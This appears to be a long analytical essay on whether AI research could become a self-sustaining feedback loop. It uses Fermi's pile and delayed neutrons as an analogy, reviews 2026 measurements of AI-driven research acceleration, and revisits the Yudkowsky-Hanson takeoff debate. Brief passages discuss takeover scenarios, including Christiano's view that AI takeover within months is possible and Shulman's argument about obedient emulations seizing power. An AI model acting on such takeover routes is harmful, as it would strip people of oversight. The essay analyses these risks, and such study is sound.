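A feedback loop's speed depends on how much each round adds and on how soon the next round can use it. Nuclear engineers rely on the delay between rounds to keep reactors under control, and Fermi's pile relied on it too. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* mentions this only in passing, noting that some neutrons come out right away and some after a delay.

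At k = 1.0006, the number of fissions takes about 1,156 rounds to double. The pile doubled every two minutes, so a round took about a tenth of a second on average, which is very slow for neutrons. More than 99% of the neutrons from a fission are prompt, meaning they come out almost instantly. Most reactors contain a moderator, a material such as water or graphite that slows neutrons down and makes them more likely to split a nucleus. In these reactors, a prompt neutron takes roughly a ten-thousandth of a second to cause the next fission, according to Denker's informal notes, *nuclear reactions*.

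The other 0.65% of neutrons are delayed. They come from fragments of the split nucleus that have to decay first, and Denker puts the typical delay at 13 seconds. Since 0.65% of 13 seconds is 0.085 seconds, this small minority of neutrons accounts for nearly all of the length of an average round. (Denker describes himself as a non-expert, and one of his figures implies a delayed share of 7%, which is about ten times too high, but his timescales are about right.)

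If every neutron were prompt, the 1,156 rounds in one doubling would take about 0.12 seconds, and the fourteen doublings that Fermi watched over 28 minutes would have taken less than two seconds. Graphite slows neutrons gradually, so a prompt round in his pile may have been closer to a thousandth of a second, but even then the fourteen doublings would have taken only about 16 seconds.

The delayed neutrons determined how fast the reaction grew because the prompt neutrons could not sustain it alone. At k = 1.0006, the prompt neutrons from one fission caused only 0.994 further fissions on average. A delayed neutron could therefore start a burst of about 170 fissions, but the burst died out in a fraction of a second, so the reaction could grow only as more delayed neutrons arrived.

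Above a k of about 1.0065, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, a condition physicists call prompt criticality. At k = 1.02 and a ten-thousandth of a second per round, the number of fissions would double every five thousandths of a second. That is about 23,000 times as fast as in Fermi's pile, with k only about 2% higher.

Fermi's reaction ran at the speed of radioactive decay, rather than the speed of neutrons as Yudkowsky concluded, because the loop depended on a few slow steps. Yudkowsky's broader point still holds, since a pile that doubles its reaction rate every two minutes is much faster than the people who spent years building it. But if AI research also depends on slow steps, they could hold back the whole loop even if they are a small part of it.

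### The same returns with longer rounds

As Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, most models of takeoff have no delay between rounds, because their equations are continuous and each improvement immediately helps with the next. In practice, somebody has to finish the new chip or train the new model before it can help.

The table shows how much this matters in the software models. Suppose that AI does all the research, with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5 (so r is 1.6), and that software efficiency would take seven months to double for the first time. The table compares the continuous equation with two versions in which the AI researchers benefit from new software only at the end of each round.

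| Years from start | Continuous | One-month rounds | Six-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 times | 3.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 31 times | 20 times | 7.7 times |
| 3 | about 75,000 times | about 670 times | 34 times |
| 4 | no finite value | about 18 billion times | about 260 times |

The returns to research are the same in all three columns. The continuous equation is a fair approximation for the first year or so, but by the third year its result is more than 2,000 times higher than the result with six-month rounds. Using a single round length is a simplification, because a developer can adopt some improvements in days and others only with the next model.

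Growth in the last two columns is faster than exponential because each round multiplies efficiency by more than the one before. With six-month rounds, the first multiplies it by 1.5 and the sixth by 2.2. But efficiency never becomes infinite, because by any given date the loop has completed a finite number of rounds and each has added a finite amount. This is true however much each round adds, and it stays true if rounds get shorter but can't fall below some minimum length.

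A curve's doubling time can keep shrinking without the curve reaching infinity at a finite date. In one of Ord's examples, a measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would be about 310 times as high after a year, and it would still be finite on every later date.

Some continuous equations also give this kind of growth. If each AI researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, then dA/dt = cA log A. This growth is doubly exponential, so it is faster than any ordinary exponential but does not reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil preferred this form because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord thinks it is a narrow special case among continuous equations, since any duplication of work or shortage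 of ideas could easily rule it out. He argues that once rounds take time, this intermediate kind of growth becomes the normal result of strong feedback.

### When infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time

In Solomonoff's toy model, computer speed reaches infinity because each doubling takes half as long as the last. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years.

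Ord turned this into a general theorem. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the amount that this round adds to the AI's ability, A. Then A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

Infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time, and the total gains from all the rounds must have no upper limit. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about motion, and the second the boundlessness condition. Meeting one by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other.

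Rounds that keep getting shorter may not be enough to meet the first condition. If the first round takes a month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month, and so on, the loop completes about 91,000 rounds in the first year. But their total length has no limit, so the loop never completes infinitely many rounds in a finite time. If the nth round takes 1/n² months instead, infinitely many rounds fit into about seven weeks.

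Moravec had already found this in his own versions of Solomonoff's model. The model reaches infinity if the speed of computers rises with the square of the number of generations, but not if it rises in proportion to that number. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), which presents a later model of the same kind, notes that Moravec called the assumptions that lead to infinity too optimistic.

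The boundlessness condition is easy to meet, because even gains that shrink every round can add up without limit. Ord uses two extreme loops to show how little the size of each gain matters. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months, which is only slightly shorter, and adds 1/n to A. Only the second loop reaches infinity at a finite date.

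However, the theorem is a poor guide to which loop would be more dangerous, because people living through a takeoff would care about how far AI gets in the next year or two, which the theorem doesn't cover. If A starts at 1, the first loop raises it to a 620-digit number in just over two months. The second loop raises it to only about 3 in that time and about 500 after 100 months, less than three weeks before A becomes infinite.

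### Floors and ceilings

Ord doubts that rounds can become arbitrarily short, because he expects every kind of research to run into some step that takes a minimum amount of time. The table shows how Solomonoff's model changes if doublings get shorter as before until they reach such a minimum.

| Shortest possible doubling | Computer speed after 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times |
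| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | about 260,000 times |

A minimum time per round changes growth from hyperbolic to exponential, but the new exponential can be far faster than the old one. If the minimum were one day, computers would double in speed about 360 times in the fifth year. That is physically impossible, so a limit on speed would stop the growth first.

Ord finds a path with both a floor and a ceiling plausible. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and progress is faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, until it levels off near the ceiling. This path assumes that each round multiplies ability by a constant factor. If each round only added a constant amount, progress at the floor would be linear.

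This path starts with a feedback loop like Yudkowsky's. Its middle resembles Hanson's account of economic history, in which one steady growth rate gives way to a much higher one. On this view, a minimum length for each round could turn the beginning of a FOOM into something like a new growth mode, though it would cover AI research and not necessarily the whole economy.

Ord lists several possible ceilings on an intelligence explosion. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn some things and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Silicon chips and neural networks may both have limits well below what physics allows. Training data might contain too little about some skills. An explosion could also stall long before these limits because of some weakness in the AI that started it. An explosion that stalled early might end at quite a different level from one that did not, although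 many discussions assume that an intelligence explosion would end close to perfect rationality.

None of these limits makes a takeoff slow by human standards. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, the world would get a decade of AI progress every year.

### What takes the time in AI research

AI research contains many feedback loops, and the time per round varies widely. Ord's rough figures range from decades for designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography (the method that prints the most advanced chips) to seconds for designing a better scaffold (the software around an AI model that gives it tools and instructions). A round of pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large body of data, takes months.

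The fast loops may be too weak to sustain themselves. An AI agent could repeatedly rewrite its own scaffold, but Ord thinks the improvements would soon run out if the model inside the scaffold stayed the same. Similarly, the prompt neutrons in Fermi's pile could not sustain the chain reaction on their own. Each new model could set off a burst of quick improvements, which would die away before the next model arrived. Progress would then depend on how often developers can train new models, however quickly an agent can rewrite its scaffold.

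Suppose developing a new AI model takes six months: two for planning and writing code, two for running experiments, and two for the training run. AI researchers who think 100 times as fast as people could do the planning and coding in less than a day. But the round would still take just over four months, so progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast. The same arithmetic limits the gain from automation in Davidson's model. For rounds to shrink to a few weeks, AI would also have to shorten the experiments and the training run.

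AI could shorten training runs by finding more efficient algorithms. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that make the next generation faster to train and to run. If the amount of computation needed to train a given model halved every round, a two-month run would become one month, then two weeks, as in Solomonoff's model. But the developer would save that time only if it didn't use the gains to train a more capable model. Ord expects training time to eventually reach a minimum in any case.

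Experiments are harder to shorten if researchers have to test their ideas on models close to the frontier. Whether they have to is the unresolved question about compute in models of the software loop. In the hardware loop, AI could shorten rounds by designing better chips for existing factories instead of waiting for a new manufacturing method, but the delay in making and installing the chips would remain. A developer could also avoid training a new model by fine-tuning the current one, which means training it further for a relatively short time. Nobody knows how far repeated fine-tuning could go before a new model became necessary.

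The companies, at least, can measure these round times. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report them, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. The reports would be useful whatever the value of r, because the same r leads to very different futures if a round takes one month rather than six.

### Measuring the other half of the loop

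It is harder to measure how much each round adds because, as with chess ratings, a change of scale can turn accelerating progress into steady progress. But if a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too. The choice of scale therefore matters much less for whether a curve goes to infinity on a certain date than for whether it grows faster than an exponential.

The choice of measure still matters when one measure can become infinite and another can't. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures, which is 100 hours for a machine that fails once every 100 hours and infinite for one that never fails. Measured in failures per hour, the difference between the two machines is only the difference between 0.01 and zero. Ord compares this to the mathematics of black holes, in which the equations once seemed to break down at the edge. Physicists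 later showed that the problem came from their coordinates and could be removed by changing them.

Ord gives the same warning about the time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like the ones in the test, but it could still be poor at learning from few examples or having new ideas. METR also says its current tasks can't give reliable estimates above 16 hours. Time horizons measure the length of the tasks AI can do, not how fast it does them, so even a very steep rise in them doesn't show that the rounds are getting shorter.

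Measuring r doesn't settle whether an explosion is under way either. Ord argues that a stretch of accelerating or slowing progress isn't conclusive, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves over its whole course, and weak growth could be followed by stronger growth. He still treats an r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but wants researchers to look also at whether r is changing and how much shorter the rounds could get. If r is close to 1, rough measurements of AI ability would be too uncertain to show whether it is above or below 1.

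### How narrow is the margin?

Yudkowsky returned to Fermi's pile in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI. This time delayed neutrons are central to the argument. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book, emphasises that a reactor has to pass k = 1 before it works at all, and that it explodes if k goes another 0.65% higher. (A reactor that goes prompt critical can destroy itself, but it does not explode like an atomic bomb, in which a round takes a few billionths of a second.)

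Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to argue that understanding kept Chicago safe. The pile stood under a sports stadium and had no containment building. Fermi avoided disaster because he knew about prompt and delayed neutrons, calculated where the danger began, and stopped at a k of 1.0006. They add that even this knowledge might not have been enough. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test was three times as powerful as expected because the designers did not know that one form of lithium in the fuel would react. If some unknown effect had raised k in Fermi's pile to 1.02 as the reaction grew, nobody could have shut it down in time.

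Adler, a former OpenAI employee, agrees with this contrast in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nuclear scientists know exactly which multiplication factor makes a reaction run out of control, but nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, whether that threshold is near or far.

The margin is narrow in uranium because only a small share of neutrons is delayed. If that share is s, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction on their own only once k passes 1/(1 − s), which is about 1.0065 when s is 0.65%. Suppose that, in AI research, half of the further improvements that each improvement triggers have to wait for a new model, and the other half arrive within days. The fast improvements could then sustain the process on their own only once k passed 2. If only 5% had to wait, the threshold would be about 1.05. The physics of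 uranium therefore gives no reason to expect a margin of less than 1% for AI.

Developers can change the share of improvements that have to wait, whereas Fermi could not change how uranium nuclei decay. A company that wants to move faster has a strong incentive to find improvements that don't need a new model and experiments that don't need a large model. If it succeeded, fewer improvements would have to wait, and the fast loops would be closer to sustaining themselves even if k stayed the same. The delays also give people time to act. Fermi had two minutes per doubling in which to put the rod back, and a developer that has to train a new model for each round can test it before letting it work on the next one. If the fast loops could sustain themselves, each round would take days or less, and the developer would have to test just as quickly or after the next round had begun.

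## Is AI research self-sustaining now?

AI companies now give much of their research work to their own AI systems, which makes it possible to measure the feedback loop. AI doing a large share of the work is weak evidence that progress has begun to feed itself, though many reports treat it as a sign of this. If improvements are counted in doublings of software efficiency, k is the number of further doublings that one doubling leads to, and progress sustains itself only when k passes 1. A company whose AI writes nearly all of its code may have a k of 0.5. Its research would run faster than before, but if it stopped adding staff and chips, each doubling would take longer than the last.

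AI research would be self-sustaining if a fixed group of researchers with better and better AI could keep speeding up progress, even if they still did some of the work. AI could also do all of the research while k stayed below 1, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published the most figures. In its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark add that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

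Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, considered what the eightfold figure implies for research as a whole. If each unit of code requires a fixed amount of other work, faster coding can raise code output only so far. A reader of his post gave the example of researchers who used to spend half their time coding. Even if coding took no time, they could only double their code output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that people are writing much more code for each unit of other work, or that AI has sped up the other work too. In the first case, the extra code is probably worth less than the rest.

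In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report as weak evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty people have estimating such gains.

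Anthropic also runs a test of Claude's abilities that doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so real training runs have not become 52 times as fast. Still, the test shows a large gain in less than a year on the kind of research task where someone else has set the goal.

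Claude is weaker at choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong path, and showed models only the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude judged whether the model or the person had proposed the better next step. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Such a model can catch some of people's mistakes, but would often make worse decisions if it were in charge.

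In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much Claude contributes to its AI research. The share of the work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none autonomously. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so they may be too generous. Even accurate ratings would not give k, because the index measures who does the work and not how much faster the next model arrives.

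OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September, gives success rates on internal research tasks, grouped by how long they would take a person. On tasks of under 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of the year, the longest tasks they could do with 80% reliability would take a person about 15 minutes, and the July figure was no higher than the average.

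Naam compared this with METR's tests, in which Mythos Preview managed three-hour coding tasks at the same reliability. He extrapolated to about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long as OpenAI's own figure. He accepts that the tasks differ, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that AI can do research projects alone that are as long as METR's tasks. OpenAI's data are less useful for measuring how much time AI saves, because a model that needs one correction during a day's work may still save most of the day.

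### How much faster progress has become

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Between August and October, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

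Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the researchers tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

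If both figures are right, progress without AI's extra help would be about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI accounts for nearly 40% of the current pace. In a pile, the share of fissions caused by earlier fissions rather than the outside source is at most k. On this rough comparison, k for Anthropic's research would be at least 0.38. It could be much higher, because a loop takes several rounds to show its full effect and Claude has been getting better at research. A k of 0.4 that has had its full effect could produce the same speedup as a k that passed 1 a few months ago.

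The confidence interval also understates the uncertainty in the 1.9 estimate. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, much of which had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

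The evidence for a change in pace depends heavily on a few unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change. He traces the estimates from at least 1.5 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, to about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model, to METR's 1.9. Anthropic did not claim a doubling in the Opus card. The last increase came from adding newer internal models, so it doesn't show that research sped up between the last two estimates. All three are above the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for this year.

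Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drove the speedup could help others go faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, and promised an analysis by Anthropic within weeks.

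METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A company can cross such a threshold with k well below 1, since a subcritical loop can still double the pace of research.

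Epoch AI's index can be used to check progress across the whole industry. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past scores on four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. But reasoning models rely on a new way of training and using AI, which can speed up progress without any feedback loop. Since then, the best public score on the index has risen from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, hardly more than the average of about 14 a year since late 2024. If Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled, the change had not yet made much difference to the best public models by September 2026.

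### Estimating k

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists and AI researchers tried to calculate the strength of the loop. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Multiplying the strengths of these three links gives k.

For the first link, they used Epoch AI's data on how scores rise with training compute, which imply that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the last link, they noted that software efficiency had roughly tripled each year, as had staff and chips for experiments. Each doubling of research effort therefore produced about one doubling of efficiency, so r is about 1.

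Almost nobody has measured how much a higher index score raises research effort, so they calculated how large the effect would have to be for k to reach 1. Each additional point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this estimate, progress at Anthropic would have been self-sustaining if switching to the newer model had made its research as a whole about 15% more productive.

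They then estimated the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's staff had since become four times as productive, as they reported in the March poll, the gain was about 9% per point. The table shows what this and other estimates would imply for k. The last column gives 1/(1 − k), the most the loop could multiply the effect of outside inputs.

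| Rise in research productivity over 16 points | Rise per point | k | Largest multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 12 times | 15% | 1 | no limit |

The first two rows match the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey. Cunningham and colleagues, who also cite the survey, think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. The figure also covers only people's own work. Research needs chips too, so total research effort would have risen by less.

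The Indian Express reports that by the autumn, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That model is presumably better than Opus 4.8, so the average gain since early 2025 would still be under 15% per point. The latest gain is harder to judge. The self-reported figure had doubled in the few months since staff were using Mythos 5, which would exceed 15% per point if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher. But these figures came from interviews and informal Slack polls. If research really had become 12 times as productive, Anthropic's models would probably be improving far more than 1.9 times as fast.

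The other two links are uncertain too. The paper cites one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three. This would make r about 2.1 and cut the required gain to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%, so k would be above 1. However, training compute has also been growing four- to fivefold a year. If software were improving tenfold as well, the index should have risen by about 25 points a year, but it has risen by about 15. Lowering the strength of the first link to match the actual rise brings k down to about 0.7.

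OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than assumed in the calculation. If so, companies are getting less progress for each unit of effort, unless algorithms are also improving faster.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger. They point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The claim that the loop is getting stronger seems much better supported than the value of 0.56, because the fourfold figure may be far too high, while the estimates of r don't yet reflect what AI has done this year.

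### Why other estimates differ

Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which means its current k is between 0.1 and 0.2. At its current strength, it could speed up research by at most 25%. METR's figures imply that AI has already sped up Anthropic's research by about 60%, so Naam and METR can't both be right about Anthropic.

Naam's arguments, made before METR published its assessment, included that there was no sign yet of faster progress and that diminishing returns will require exponentially more chips and money, according to Noahpinion's November summary of the debate, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* METR's assessment weakens the first argument, although the public index still gives it some support. In the same summary, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but argue that each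 unit of it has become more expensive. Rising costs count against a self-sustaining loop only if they outpace the extra work that AI can do.

Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, consider a later stage in their September 2026 paper. Their tenfold rise in the pace of progress starts from full automation of AI research. At that point k equals r, as long as chips for experiments don't run short, and the estimates of r that they use are above 1. This is compatible with Cunningham's calculation, in which a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by only about half a doubling because people still do much of the work. As AI takes over the remaining tasks, k could rise from about 0.5 to above 1 even if finding new ideas got no easier.

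The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a sudden change because he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, in which AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous open problems within a few years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests how this burst might end. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes the whole about 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to it can make the whole more than twice as efficient. So k might be above 1 for a while, but it would then fall.

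The METR assessment has led some forecasters to expect much faster progress. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now thinks an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months is possible and wants companies to pause. Thezvi also expects rapid progress in 2027 but worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. He warns that the data are noisy and that a small difference in acceleration can greatly change the predicted dates. These forecasts add no evidence on k, since they mostly interpret the same measurements.

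### What world output shows so far

The economy shows no sign yet of a new growth mode. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (July 2026) describes productivity growth as fairly strong but unremarkable, with no significant disruption to employment. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

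This is weak evidence about whether a transition is coming, because the first year of one like Hanson's example would be indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuations in growth. The revenue of AI companies has been growing roughly threefold a year, doubling every seven or eight months. An industry that made up 0.1% of world output and kept tripling each year would reach 8% in about four years. But, as Hanson noted, most fast-growing industries slow down before they change overall growth.

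AI research could also become self-sustaining and speed up software progress for some time while the rest of the economy grew as usual. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broad ones that most jobs need. AI can practise writing faster code over and over because the results are easy to check, but it is harder to check how well a hospital is managed.

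### A reading that would show k above 1

Fermi knew that his pile had passed the threshold because the neutron intensity kept rising while the outside source stayed the same. AI companies keep increasing their outside inputs. Their staff grew by a factor of two to three each year from 2023 to 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Faster progress alone can't show that k has passed 1, since a subcritical loop also speeds up progress, and more so when its inputs are growing.

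The clearest evidence would come from a company whose staff and computing power stopped growing, perhaps because electricity or money ran short. If k were below 1, each doubling of the company's software efficiency would take longer than the last. If the doublings kept getting shorter over several generations of models, k would be above 1. One or two short doublings would not show this, because they might be a temporary burst.

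A company could get an earlier, less direct reading without stopping its growth by randomly assigning research teams to the newest or the previous model, with the same computing power, and comparing what they discovered after a few months. This would measure the middle link in Cunningham's calculation, which so far rests on people's guesses about their own productivity. A gain of more than about 15% per index point would put k above 1, if the estimates for the other two links are right. To check those estimates, the company would also have to publish how fast its algorithms were improving and how it divided its research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers.

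## One laboratory or the whole economy?

A chain reaction happens in one place. When Fermi's pile passed its critical point, uranium elsewhere was unaffected. Farming and industry spread from one people to another, and most of the growth they caused took place far from where they began. Yudkowsky and Hanson therefore disagreed about where AI's growth would happen as well as how fast.

Hanson wrote in a post of 18 November 2008 that his largest disagreement with Yudkowsky was over the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it at under 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. The post is included in their book.

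A fast takeoff could happen in one laboratory or across the whole economy. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky allowed that a worldwide population of AI systems might go critical together, and he discussed local and distributed explosions in a separate section. In Hanson's scenario, the whole world economy would double every few months. One project would pull far ahead only if it improved faster than everyone else and others could not copy or buy what it had.

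### What the first farmers and industrialists gained

In *History of Transition Inequality*, a post from June 2008, Hanson compared how well the pioneers of each growth mode did. Early humans replaced nearly everybody else, and at a few points in prehistory only a few thousand individuals left descendants who are alive today. Invading farmers did less well. In Europe, Africa and Bali they supplied about 20–50% of the later population, and the rest came from locals who learned to farm in time to survive. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500. Hanson doubted that more than half of people today descend from them, so he estimated that starting the Industrial Revolution had multiplied their share by less than 2.5. (His own numbers give 2.8.)

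Hanson acknowledged that Europeans gained more in income. One reader objected that the inequality that matters is in power, not descendants. The objection is good because European states had conquered much of the world by 1900 without filling it with their descendants.

Hanson's figures also don't show how long the pioneers stayed ahead. Farming took nearly 3,000 years to spread from Greece to Britain, or about three doublings of output at the rate Hanson fitted. The United States overtook Britain in income per head around 1900, more than a century after the first cotton mills. By then, according to Christiano's list, the world economy had doubled twice since 1765. If a lead in the next growth mode also lasted two or three doublings, and each doubling took three months, the lead would last six to nine months. Two rough cases are weak evidence, but they suggest measuring a lead in doublings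 as well as in years.

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson gave three reasons why pioneers had gained less with each new growth mode. People had become better at sharing know-how, so a new idea could spread without its owners replacing everybody else. They had also come to depend on one another. Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe, which was part of the same economy, while Western Europe gained much more on outsiders. Finally, each doubling of output took fewer human generations, so the pioneers' descendants had less time to outnumber other people. At 25 years per generation, a doubling took about 9,000 generations under hunting, 36 under farming and less than one under industry.

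AI would reverse the last of these trends, because a company can copy a trained system within hours. Hanson noted that this reason was sensitive to changes in generation time, and he relied more on the other two.

Hanson also cited a team that had tried to improve its own tools. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson argued that this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky thought the comparison with AI was bizarre, because a mouse does not improve the brain of the engineer who uses it.

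### Chimpanzees and rival companies

Yudkowsky preferred older precedents, such as the first self-copying molecule, which had nothing to share improvements with and from which all life descends. In *Surprised by Brains*, posted on 23 November 2008, he imagined a sceptic at the dawn of humanity who sees no reason why only one species should take off. Because chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with humans, the sceptic expects them to be 95% as good at trading ideas. A believer answers that the effort of explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would outweigh anything the chimpanzee could give in return. Yudkowsky agreed with a commenter that this was only a surface analogy. He wanted to show how absurd human intelligence would have sounded before it existed.

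Hanson replied that chimpanzees missed out because useful genes can't easily cross from one species to another. Among humans, innovations have also spread by imitation and communication, which has limited what pioneers gain. He asked what barrier would stop the next innovations from spreading the same way.

Yudkowsky thought it was obvious why a self-improving AI's gains would not spread through the economy. The AI would mostly rewrite its own mind, and a human can't install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons. This explains why people would fall behind, but not why other AIs would. Hanson then asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to other AIs, and why even an unfriendly AI would not trade with them instead of going to war.

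Hanson's question is the better one for the AI systems companies now build. A rival that learns a new training method can use it, and anyone who steals a system's trained weights has the whole system. The barrier between AI companies is secrecy, which can be strong for a while but is weaker than the barrier between species, since chimpanzees cannot copy human brains. In 2008, a reader pointed out to Hanson that people could see how a farm or a factory worked, whereas code that stays on its owner's server is very hard to reverse-engineer.

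In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson argued that the transitions to humans, farming and industry all seem to have come mainly from better ways to share innovations. If so, a project that cuts itself off gives up what made earlier transitions fast. This is a strong argument against a takeoff led by a small team in a basement. It is weaker against one led by a company running millions of AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues think a leading developer eventually could. Those AI researchers would form a larger research community than any in history, and they could share everything with one another while keeping it from outsiders.

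Growth that starts worldwide could also end with power concentrated among a few. In the 2008 debate, Carl Shulman made this point about Hanson's own scenario, an economy of brain emulations. Owners could copy the most productive emulation without limit, so even a slightly better one could outbid the others for hardware and replace them. Hanson's scenario also required whole groups of emulations to accept deletion when they could no longer cover their costs. Shulman argued that if owners could make emulations that obedient, someone could also use an obedient population to take over the world.

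### The small team with a big idea

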